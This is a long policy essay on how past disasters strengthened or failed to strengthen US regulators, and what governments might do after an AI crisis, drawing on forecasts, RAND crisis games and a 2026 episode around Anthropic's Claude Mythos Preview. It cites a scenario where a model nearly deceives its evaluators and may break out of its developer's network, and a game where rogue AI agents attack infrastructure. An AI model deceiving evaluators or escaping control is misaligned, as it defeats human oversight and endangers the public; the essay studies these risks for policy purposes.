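A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. When women took it early in pregnancy, it caused severe birth defects, most visibly missing or shortened limbs, in roughly 10,000 babies worldwide. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the manufacturer for better safety data and never approved the drug. But the manufacturer had given the drug to American doctors for loosely supervised trials, and it harmed at least 17 babies in the United States.

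The Washington Post published Kelsey's story in July 1962, and President Kennedy signed a new drug law less than three months later, on 10 October. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about prices, and other senators had gutted his bill only weeks before the story appeared. Under the old law, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA failed to object within a set period. The new law required the FDA's approval and made companies prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. It left out the price measures Kefauver cared about most.

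Ten years later the FDA was using the law to remove older drugs that did not work, and in 1973 the Supreme Court upheld its right to do so. The disaster explains these powers better than it explains the agency's size. The FDA's budget had been growing since 1955, when a citizens' committee urged the government to enlarge it at least threefold. Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency, *Reputation and Power* (2010), argues that its reviewers were already asking for evidence that drugs worked in the 1950s, so the law partly confirmed their existing practice.

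### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of cooling water, and about half the reactor core melted. Nobody died at the time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, estimated that the accident would cause about one extra cancer in the area. At *Three Mile Island*, a hearing the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee held thirty years later, a senator said the clean-up took nearly 14 years and cost about $1 billion.

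President Carter appointed an inquiry two weeks after the accident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reported in October. It harshly criticized the NRC and recommended replacing its five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the NRC's five-member commission, but he replaced its chairman and asked Congress to give the new one more power.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came out of the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island stronger. It issued no new operating licences for about a year and began to require emergency plans for the area around each plant. It had started stationing inspectors at some plants in 1978, and it now put at least one at every plant. In June 1980, Congress raised the maximum fine for a violation from $5,000 to $100,000. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* counted 146 new inspectors in the first wave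 of hiring. A Bowdoin College course page, citing the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin, reports that the NRC's budget rose 30 per cent, from $325.8 million to $423 million. Inflation was above 10 per cent a year, so the real increase was much smaller. In 1989 the budget was still about $420 million, which was worth much less than at the start of the decade.

The electricity companies also set up an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in December 1979. The Nation describes the industry's reforms as an attempt to head off stricter government rules. The institute's teams, which include engineers on loan from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and give it a grade that chief executives see but the public does not. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explained that competitors accepted this because each expected another serious accident anywhere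 to threaten all of them. But he found that the institute needed a regulator behind it. It had criticized the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect, and they lost their jobs after the NRC shut the plant down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

A 1995 study in the Journal of Applied Econometrics, cited by The Nation, found that nuclear plants became "substantially less profitable" under the new rules. Orders for new plants had already collapsed in the mid-1970s because of rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand, though opponents of nuclear power often credit the accident with ending construction.

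### The financial crisis and the consumer bureau

American employers cut about 8.7 million jobs during the financial crisis and its aftermath, and several million families lost their homes. Within three weeks of the failure of Lehman Brothers in September 2008, Congress authorized up to $700 billion to rescue the banks. It took until July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed, to pass the law that created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

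Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, had proposed such an agency in 2007, before the crisis. She argued that the government kept dangerous toasters off the market but did little about dangerous mortgages. Seven agencies shared responsibility for consumer lending, and most of them focused more on whether banks were sound. The new bureau took over their consumer work and could write rules for lenders, examine large banks and many other lenders, and sue them.

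Congress also gave the bureau an unusually protected source of funding. Its money comes from the Federal Reserve, and its director decides how much to request, up to a legal cap, so its opponents could not cut its funding through the yearly appropriations bills. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Cap | Amount requested | Staff |
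|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $498 million | $161 million | 663 |
| 2013 | $598 million | $518 million | not given |
| 2024 | $785 million | $729 million | 1,758 |
| 2025 | $823 million, cut to $446 million | $494 million, before the cut | 1,421 |
| 2026 | $467 million | $221 million by June | 1,174 in March |

In 2020, ten years after the Dodd-Frank Act created it, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was intact, but its inflation-adjusted spending did not pass its 2017 level until 2024. In early 2018, Mick Mulvaney, the bureau's acting head, requested no funding for one quarter and spent its reserves instead.

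The large cuts to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) came in 2025. President Trump dismissed its director, which a 2020 Supreme Court ruling allowed him to do at will, and later put Russell Vought, the White House budget director, in charge. Republicans in Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding from the Federal Reserve through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. Their first Senate draft set the cap at zero, but they settled on a 46 per cent cut after the Senate's parliamentarian advised that a zero cap broke the rules for such bills. The administration then argued that the Federal Reserve had no money to give the bureau because it was running at a loss. By September 2026 three federal judges had rejected this argument, according to National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*.

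Vought first tried to reduce the staff to 207 people, and a later plan would have kept 556. The CFPB said the later layoffs were necessary because its last budget under President Biden had set aside $526 million for pay, more than the entire new cap. Some cuts were unavoidable, but if the bureau had spent the same share of its budget on pay, the cap would have covered roughly 1,000 people, nearly twice as many as management wanted to keep.

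The layoffs have not gone ahead. In July 2026 a judge put them on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director, under an agreement between the bureau and its union that Berry (2026), in *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, reported. The staff shrank anyway. About 200 regional employees left after an order to move to Washington, which the bureau later dropped, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Won’t Force Employees to Move to D.C., The American Banker Reports*. State officials and private lawyers have begun to bring some of the cases that the bureau no longer does. Ballard Spahr's *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026) thinks it could regain its former stature in 2029, after the next presidential election. (Ballard Spahr is a law firm that advises lenders, so it has some interest in telling them that the danger has not passed.)

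### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. Eleven people died, and the well caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. The Minerals Management Service, an office of the Interior Department, was the responsible regulator. It leased areas of seabed to oil companies, inspected their rigs and collected the government's share of the revenue, which totaled more than $210 billion over the agency's lifetime.

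Before the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, investigators had already found serious problems at the Minerals Management Service, including employees who had accepted gifts, drugs and sex from people in the industry. *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service* (Hogue, 2010) describes reforms that were under way before the spill, but their direction changed afterwards. A House bill introduced in September 2009 would have merged nearly all of the service with the office that leased federal land for drilling, to make things simpler for companies. In July 2010 the House passed a version of the bill that would have split the service into three.

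Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service on 19 May 2010, 29 days after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, without waiting for Congress. A separate revenue office opened that October. A year later the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over inspection. Salazar also suspended deepwater drilling for several months and issued stricter rules on well design.

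At the time of the Deepwater Horizon spill, about 55 inspectors covered some 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf. The number rose to roughly 90 within four years, and the safety bureau had a budget of about $200 million in 2012. That budget can't be compared directly with its predecessor's, which also covered leasing and revenue collection. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2012) found that the department had completed its reorganization but was still struggling to carry out the new requirements. A later GAO review found that the safety bureau had not fully fixed the weaknesses in investigation and enforcement that post-spill inquiries had identified.

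Congress never wrote the split into law, so a later secretary could undo it. In 2019, during Trump's first term, the department relaxed parts of the safety rules. In April 2026 it announced that it would reunite leasing and inspection in a new Marine Minerals Administration. Officials promised better coordination and no change to safety rules (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*). The revenue office remains separate (Mondaq, *Coming Full Circle*). The department completed the merger in July over the objections of Democrats and environmental groups (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). In late August, Patteson (2026) reported in *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* that the new agency's acting director was leaving for Halliburton, which had cemented the Deepwater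 Horizon well.

The consumer bureau lost a third of its staff in under two years, but it still exists because only Congress can abolish it. No statute required the offshore reform, so after 16 years one secretary was able to end it in about three months.

### Taking promotion away from regulation

Breaking up the offshore agency was a familiar remedy for having one agency both promote and police an industry. The usual model is the break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1954 Congress gave the commission, which already handled nuclear weapons, the jobs of encouraging private nuclear power and regulating its safety. By the early 1970s the commission's own scientists were questioning in public hearings whether emergency cooling systems would work, and critics accused its leaders of ignoring the scientists' concerns. In October 1974 Congress abolished the commission. Safety went to the new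 Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and weapons, research and promotion went to an agency that soon became the Energy Department.

No disaster prompted the breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission. President Nixon proposed it in 1973 because of energy shortages, and part of its appeal was an agency that could concentrate on developing energy. Promoters of nuclear power also had reasons to want the regulators in a separate agency. The split changed less than its supporters hoped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the old commission's regulatory staff, and in 1979 the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that some of the old promotional attitude remained.

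Governments have separated safety regulation from industry promotion many times. In 1973 the U.S. Interior Department moved mine inspectors out of the bureau responsible for developing mineral resources. Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's duties in 1996, after the ValuJet crash. Japan took nuclear safety away from its industry ministry after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is a variant, because Congress gave it consumer protection duties previously held by agencies that focused mostly on the health of banks.

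The argument for separation is that an agency's leaders will favour the task that brings them money and praise. A lease sale produces revenue at once, while nobody notices a blowout that an inspector prevented. But Christopher Carrigan, a political scientist who studied the Minerals Management Service, doubts that its structure was to blame. He thinks the service pushed offshore drilling because Congress, successive presidents and much of the public wanted cheap oil. If he is right, a separate safety bureau would face the same pressure, and the conflict would only move up to the secretary's office. Hogue adds that taking gifts from companies is a different problem from conflicting missions, and may need a different remedy.

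Carrigan also argues that keeping competing missions in one agency can sometimes work better than separating them. He compared regulators across the federal government using scores that the White House budget office gave their programmes. The Cato Institute's review points out that the executive branch was grading itself, though Carrigan saw no obvious bias in the results. The scores are also a weak measure of restraint, because an efficient regulator can score well whether its rules are strict or lax.

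In AI, the closest counterpart to the old Atomic Energy Commission is the NSA, which uses the models it classifies as dangerous. Separating the two roles would mean moving the classification to a body that does not use the models in operations. The commission's history suggests that this body would also need staff from outside the NSA.

### The conditions, and cases that break them

In most of these disasters, Americans could see the harm at home, they could blame a particular industry, the government had a regulator or a draft plan ready, and no foreign rival seemed likely to gain if the United States became more cautious. Each condition probably helps, but none holds in every case.

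Severe harm at home is neither necessary nor sufficient for stronger regulation. Most of thalidomide's victims lived abroad, the accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody, and Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission without an accident to prompt it. In 2013 an explosion at a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people and wrecked part of the town, but Congress passed no new safety law. The Environmental Protection Agency took until January 2017 to issue stricter rules, and the next administration withdrew most of them.

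Congress created a new regulator after the 2008 financial crisis even though politicians could blame mortgage brokers, banks, rating agencies, careless borrowers, government-backed lenders or the Federal Reserve. Blame can be too narrow to strengthen regulators, because when one company is at fault, others can argue that the rules are adequate. In April 2010, fifteen days before the Deepwater Horizon exploded, 29 miners died at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. Investigators blamed the owner, Massey Energy, and prosecutors later convicted its chief executive of conspiring to break safety rules.

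Upper Big Branch also shows that a regulator and a plan may not be enough for a disaster to strengthen regulation. The Mine Safety and Health Administration already existed, and the House had passed a tougher mining bill in 2008. A new bill failed in the House in December 2010, just after Republicans had won control of the next House. The oil spill may have drawn attention away from the miners, but this can't be tested.

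Of the conditions that let disasters strengthen regulators, the lack of a foreign rival probably matters most for AI, because officials in both American parties say China would benefit from American caution. Earlier arguments of this kind were common but weaker, because none involved a military threat. Banks warned that business would move to London, and oil companies warned that rigs would leave for Brazil and Africa. After Three Mile Island, when the country depended on foreign oil, President Carter called nuclear power a national necessity.

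Countries have occasionally chosen restraint even when facing a military rival. In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. The treaty also bound the Soviet Union, which answered the objection that caution would help Moscow. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that underground testing continued, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

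### Choosing cases by their outcome

Thalidomide, Three Mile Island, the 2008 crisis and Deepwater Horizon are famous in this context because regulators gained from them. Like a list of crises that enlarged the government, these cases are selected by outcome, and the conditions they share may be just as common among disasters that changed nothing. Coglianese and Carrigan (2012) similarly argue in *Oversight in Hindsight*, which discusses reform, that a calamity alone does not prove the regulatory system has broken down. Judging that also requires knowing how often the same rules had prevented a calamity.

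A fairer method is to list every disaster of one kind before looking at what followed. Birkland's comparison of earthquakes with hurricanes partly did this. Mining suits the method because accidents recur and the government counts the deaths. Since 1968, six American mine disasters have each killed at least 25 people.

| Disaster | Deaths | Federal response within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Farmington, West Virginia, 1968 | 78 | New coal mine safety law |
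| Hurricane Creek, Kentucky, 1970 | 38 | No new law |
| Sunshine, Idaho, 1972 | 91 | No new law, but a separate inspection agency |
| Scotia, Kentucky, 1976 | 26 | New law for all mines |
| Wilberg, Utah, 1984 | 27 | No new law |
| Upper Big Branch, West Virginia, 2010 | 29 | No new law |

Two of the six disasters led to a law within two years, but the deadliest did not. Six cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and each new law left Congress less to add after the next disaster. Hurricane Creek, for example, happened exactly a year after President Nixon signed the 1969 act, so the obvious complaint was that inspectors were not enforcing it.

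Two smaller accidents suggest that new safety laws depend heavily on public attention. On 23 September 2001, when the country was preoccupied with terrorism, explosions at a mine in Brookwood, Alabama, killed thirteen miners, and no new law followed. In January 2006, twelve miners died at the Sago mine in West Virginia, where television crews had gathered and broadcast a false report that the men were alive. Congress passed a new safety law within six months.

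## What writers on AI and crisis exercises expect

Writers on AI disagree about what a government would do after a frightening AI event. Some expect it to restrict AI companies. Some expect it to take over AI development and race China, and others think little would change because people would dispute what had happened. A few expect a government to stop a dangerous system and then develop it itself. Since 2025, researchers have also run exercises in which officials and experts respond to invented AI crises, and have recorded what the participants asked for.

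### Waiting for a warning shot

The hope that a frightening but survivable incident would bring restraint rests on the view that people ignore a known danger until something makes it vivid. Many Americans had heard of Soviet missile tests before October 1957 but didn't think about what the tests meant until Sputnik. On this view, an AI incident that hurt people would make the public think about risks that experts already describe. Voters would turn against the companies, and legislators would pass limits that were already drafted.

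Some of the people who most want to halt advanced AI development doubt that an AI shock would lead to effective limits. The shock would have to come early enough for limits to help. It would have to be sudden, because people get used to gradual change, and surprising, because a harm that everyone expected changes few minds. The public would have to blame AI, whether or not AI was responsible. People would also have to want less AI afterwards, but a scare can just as easily make them want more.

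| Event | Why it might alarm people | Why restraint might not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic from a virus designed with AI | Sudden and deadly | Investigators may never show that AI helped, and doctors would want more AI to fight it |
| AI-run attack on power or water supplies | Disrupts daily life at once | Governments buy AI for defence, and a hostile state takes the blame |
| AI that speeds up military targeting | Shows officials how powerful AI is | The work is secret and gradual, and armies want more of it |
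| Armed robots controlling a crowd | Frightening pictures | People blame the police or the robot's manufacturer |

There is reason to doubt that an AI-enabled pandemic would empower safety institutions. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with AI might carry no sign of AI's role. The AI's developer could search its records for conversations that helped the attacker, but it may not have kept them or may not want to admit what it found. The attacker could also have divided the work among several accounts and models. Governments have done rather little to prepare for the next pandemic, even though COVID-19 caused at least 15 million excess deaths.

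In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline, and drivers queued for petrol. The attack damaged no equipment, but it probably made a stronger impression on Americans than the 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. The US government responded with its first compulsory cybersecurity rules for pipelines, which applied to operators like Colonial, the victim of the attack. An AI attack on a water company could likewise lead to stricter rules for water companies and none for AI developers.

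The hope that an AI shock would lead to restraint would look mistaken if AI plainly caused many deaths, the public was angry, and two years later no government had put a binding limit on developers. Defenders of that hope could always reply that the event was not clear enough, so they would need to say beforehand which events would count as a test.

### A government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the US government to accelerate AI development. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that AI systems will soon do the work of AI researchers, speeding up progress so much that the leading country could gain a decisive military advantage. He also argues that private companies could not protect such systems from Chinese spies, and that once officials understood this, they would not leave the work to a start-up, just as they would not have left the atomic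 bomb to one. He expects some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. The government would not have to seize the companies outright, since they might join on terms like those the Pentagon has with its large contractors. Their best researchers would move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner's scenario does not require a disaster. AI's capabilities alone might change officials' minds as quickly as COVID-19 did in early 2020. An administration's earlier policy would be a poor guide to its response. Chorev and Predd (2025) recall in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that George W. Bush planned to reduce American commitments abroad until the attacks of 11 September.

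He also thinks a government project would be safer than a race between companies, because a country with a comfortable lead could slow down at the dangerous moments without falling behind. Restraint would then depend on the officials running the project, as it depended on Eisenhower after Sputnik.

Aschenbrenner's forecast is easier to test than most because he gave dates. It will have failed if, at the end of 2028, the companies still own their models and decide what to build, however many defence contracts they have signed. The NSA's new role in 2026 does not settle whether he was right, because the agency classifies models but does not direct their development.

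### Events that people explain away

An AI shock may also change little. Companies release new models so often that few people notice which one marked a change. Some people fear mass unemployment, some fear for children who confide in chatbots, and others fear engineered diseases or human extinction, so an incident that confirms one group's fears may leave the others unmoved. Each party can also blame something other than the AI, such as a careless user or a foreign government.

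AI companies also have an argument for continuing development after a shock. When Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that hackers had used its Claude model to carry out most of a spying campaign, it argued that such models were still worth building because defenders needed the same abilities.

That reply shows a flaw in the idea that disputed events change little. A dispute over the cause makes it hard to pass restrictions, because a legislature needs to know whom to restrict. It is a much smaller obstacle to defence spending, as the biodefence budgets after the anthrax letters showed. An unexplained AI attack might therefore lead to larger budgets for the agencies that promise protection, but no new restrictions on developers. If Congress approved such money while experts still disagreed about AI's part in the event, that would be evidence against the idea that little would change. A binding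 law on developers, passed under the same uncertainty, would be stronger evidence against it.

### Stopping a system and then taking it over

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a crisis in which a government both empowers safety institutions and accelerates militarized AI development. A company's earlier AI system made its research two to three times faster, and its new one makes it about ten times faster. Tests suggest that the new system can nearly deceive its evaluators, and the safety staff fear it will soon be able to break out of the company's network. They ask for a slowdown, but the company's leaders refuse because a less careful rival might develop more advanced AI first.

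Wasil and colleagues think officials who noticed in time should, within 48 hours, halt development, secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and call in experts on AI and national security. Over the next weeks to years, the government would probably decide that the technology was too dangerous for private companies, nationalize its development and seek an agreement with China. If China accepted limits that each side could verify, a treaty or a joint project might follow. Otherwise the United States might run a national project and restrict China's access to chips and research, with a serious risk that the race would leave scientists too little time to make the systems safe.

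Security needs lead a government from halting an AI system to taking it over. A government that wants nobody else to have the weights needs guarded buildings, isolated networks and staff with clearances. In a related scenario about stolen weights, Wasil and colleagues suggest making the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies responsible for securing them. The safety institutes are involved earlier, as testers. An order to stop a dangerous system could therefore, within months, put it under the control of an agency focused on capabilities.

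The halt is the least developed part of the scenario. Wasil and colleagues name no law that would let officials order it in those 48 hours, and a company might challenge it in court. They counted on Biden's executive order, since revoked, to make developers report safety tests. They also wanted an emergency office for AI, modelled on the White House pandemic office that Congress created after COVID-19. The pandemic office had lost nearly all its staff by mid-2025.

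"Both at once" can describe almost any outcome, so this forecast needs a strict reading, in which the same emergency leads officials to stop a system and then to run its development. It would count against the forecast if a government took over AI development without having stopped anything, or if it stopped a system but left it with its developer under a regulator's supervision.

### Does being ahead make a country safer?

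Much of the case for an AI race assumes that the leading country is safer. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against one version of this assumption, that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He asks whether dropping safeguards would bring the security that supporters of deregulation promise, leaving aside whether the race is real.

Abiri argues that removing safeguards to stay ahead of China would make the United States safer only if three things were true. The American lead would have to last, but the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Safeguards would have to slow companies down, but clear rules often help them by reducing uncertainty. And the extra speed would have to prevent more harm than the missing safeguards allow. Abiri thinks the missing safeguards would do more harm, first through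 hacking and disinformation, later through biological weapons, and eventually through systems that nobody can control.

The figure on the performance gap comes from early 2025, and a gap that closes in a year can open again. A short lead can also be very useful to an intelligence agency, because an unpublished software flaw is useful until someone fixes it. One of the reviews of environmental regulation that Abiri cites found generally small effects on competitiveness, which supports the claim that rules do little harm better than the claim that they help. Abiri's argument is strongest against leaving the companies alone. The objection to the tight state control that Aschenbrenner wants is narrower. If rivals catch up within a year or so, a secret project gains about that much time.

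Critics of the AI race are no longer the only ones arguing for caution. Jackson (2026), writing for the research organization RAND, argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be core parts of a competitive AI strategy.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute worry about what happens to the word "safety." They start from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the formal study of risk. Starr separated the job of engineers, who estimate how likely a technology is to kill people, from that of elected representatives and regulators, who decide how much of that risk the public should bear. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk of ordinary life.

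AI has no agreed limit of this kind. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some safety organizations have filled the gap, citing the race with China and the fear of extinction. Terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" have strict meanings in engineering, but the two writers say AI developers use them so loosely that a system can look safe without meeting the standards that apply to other military equipment. This would speed up military use of unreliable systems that an enemy could exploit.

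They are less convincing when they treat fear of extinction mainly as a way to speed up adoption, since many people who hold that fear want development to stop. But they identify a way for a safety institute to grow after a shock without restraining anyone. If its main work became approving models for military use, its budget and staff would grow, and militarized AI development would speed up with its approval. To tell whether the institute was restraining anyone, an observer would have to check how often it found a military system unfit and whether the Pentagon then stopped using it.

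### What players asked for in invented crises

RAND has run the largest known series of AI crisis games. Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios in about a year. In a typical session, ten to sixteen people play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, for two hours. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players hear about an event, recommend a response, and then learn that the situation has changed.

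Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report on four sessions of a crisis game that began in spring 2025. The players first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories.

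Before the players knew the cause, their plans depended on whom they suspected, as in the hypothetical case of the water utility. If they suspected China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent a move on Taiwan. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks, which they could not seek while also treating China as the attacker.

The players asked for quick analysis of AI models, perhaps with the companies' help, and for ways to shut down vulnerable machines and restore essential services from backups. They wanted a private channel to Beijing and ways to attack the rogue AI, from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In every session, some players also wanted a plan to keep developing AI during the crisis because they expected to need it for defence.

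The players were also asked how to prevent another attack. Yet the capabilities and plans that Smith and colleagues list include no limit on training or releasing new models, and no regulator or safety institute to enforce one. The request for quick analysis comes closest to what CAISI does, but the players were unsure who should do the analysis.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a second scenario, in which players learned that China was spending $200 billion to build human-level AI within a year. Then an American company claimed to have reached that level and asked for government support. Over six sessions, players often recommended investing capital, loosening energy rules and giving the companies access to secret data. Those who feared falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those who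 worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. The first group's recommendations resemble a mild form of Aschenbrenner's project, with the state paying and the company keeping the model.

Players set different priorities when the crisis was a pandemic. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 people about a pandemic that began with the accidental release of a virus made with AI. The players' first priority was better surveillance for outbreaks. They also wanted more intelligence and counterintelligence, but disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. Health agencies would probably gain from such a shock, as they did after the anthrax letters, and intelligence agencies would probably gain almost as much.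 International bodies might gain less. After an exercise on AI and biology at the 2025 Munich Security Conference, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) judged that institutions such as the Biological Weapons Convention lacked the means to deal with the problem.

European officials asked for something closer to a safety institute. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), fifteen to twenty senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had received government funding, to carry out large numbers of cyberattacks. The players found that they had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and that acting against the company meant admitting their own failure. They wanted agreed thresholds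 for declaring a crisis and independent experts who could test models. Then a rival model appeared that anyone could download, and their power over FlowGPT's developer no longer helped.

The difference may come more from the scenarios than from where the players were based. The European players had a company to question from the start, while the Americans faced an unknown attacker. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models, also helped develop the European exercises. In a game run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington that July, members of Congress knew from the start that the attackers were Chinese hackers using AI against ports and railways during a Taiwan crisis, according to ThreatCluster's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Simulated in Taiwan Crisis War Game* (2026). Players in a game that opens this way have little reason to discuss how companies should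 test their models.

### How far to trust the games

RAND describes its aim as preparedness and does not claim to predict anything. Players in the Robot Insurgency sessions did not have to prepare and discussed courses of action that the organizers had written. The organizers also adjusted the scenario between sessions. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four sessions, and analysts filled the rest. One session had one official among twelve players.

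The players did not have to find money or win a vote, so the games can suggest whom officials would call in the first week but offer almost no evidence about which agency would have the larger budget five years later. The choice of roles also matters. The Principals Committee brings together the heads of departments such as Defense, State and the Treasury, so a player who asked for better intelligence was speaking for an agency with a seat on the committee, while the FTC and CAISI did not have one.

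The funding probably did not cause the neglect of regulators. Several donors behind the Robot Insurgency report, including Open Philanthropy and the programmer Jaan Tallinn, are known for supporting work on AI risk. RAND says donors have no influence on its findings, and any influence would presumably have pushed the players towards limits on developers.

RAND could cheaply test how the choice of roles affects the results by giving the same crisis to a dozen groups and adding the roles of CAISI head and FTC chairman to half of them. If only those groups asked for limits on developers, who attends the first meeting would matter more than the details of the attack.

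## Spring 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and the move of model testing to the NSA

In April 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. The flaws were in all the major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave early access to selected security researchers and organizations through Project Glasswing, a programme that later grew to about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries.

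The model had harmed nobody, but officials feared that criminals or a foreign army with a similar model could break into banks and power companies faster than those companies could fix their software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was one of the first to warn about this risk. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that his concern for the financial system helped persuade Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to reopen contact with Anthropic after its fight with the Pentagon.

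Outsiders could not easily judge how alarmed to be, because the evidence came from tests that Anthropic or the government ran. In June Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, claimed that the NSA's director had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official then told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood. DiMolfetta reported that, by the official's account, the NSA's own testers had used the model in an authorized exercise against internal networks. Both accounts suggest that the model was capable, but only Warner's makes the episode sound like an emergency.

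### A director for four days, an announcement for a week

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, seemed well placed to benefit from the alarm because it already tested models for hacking ability. In April, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, became its director, but he held the post for only four days.

Accounts of Burns's departure differ. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a Commerce Department official said that while Burns was still joining, the department had chosen Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The Washington Post, as summarized by MeriTalk, reported that the White House made Burns leave after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the White House had asked him to resign, so the Post's version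 seems more likely. If it is right, CAISI lost its director because of the feud with Anthropic, which had started before Mythos.

At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios, to help run the office. The invitation became public only in October, when a senior Commerce official described it to The Information, according to CNA.

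On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and described itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. The agreements allowed testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies could take part. By the following Monday the announcement had disappeared from the department's website (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). Neither the department nor the White House explained why. According to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, White House officials told CAISI to remove the page while they finished an executive order. They probably did not want the office to advertise itself as the industry's main contact when the order was about to name others.

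Few people in Congress objected to giving the intelligence agencies a role. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought it would be "insane" for them not to have early access to models useful for hacking, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). But he wanted the Commerce Department to have a role too.

### The order of 2 June

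The White House weakened the review of new models as it redrafted the order. An early draft would have made the review compulsory, Tom's Hardware reported. The draft that Trump abandoned in May would have given the government 90 days with a model, and the order he signed gave it no more than 30. He dropped the May draft over worries that it would make American companies less competitive, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Fear of falling behind China and other rivals therefore limited the order even while officials were alarmed about Mythos.

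Most of the order, as published in the Federal Register, concerns ordinary cyber defence.

| Section | Task | Who leads | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a), 2(b) | Give priority to defending military and intelligence networks | Committee on National Security Systems; Secretary of War | 2 July |
| 2(c) | Issue directives to civilian agencies and help local operators get AI tools | CISA, for Homeland Security | 2 July |
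| 2(d) | Set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes | Treasury | 2 July |
| 2(e) | Look for grant money for AI that detects flaws | White House budget office | 2 July |
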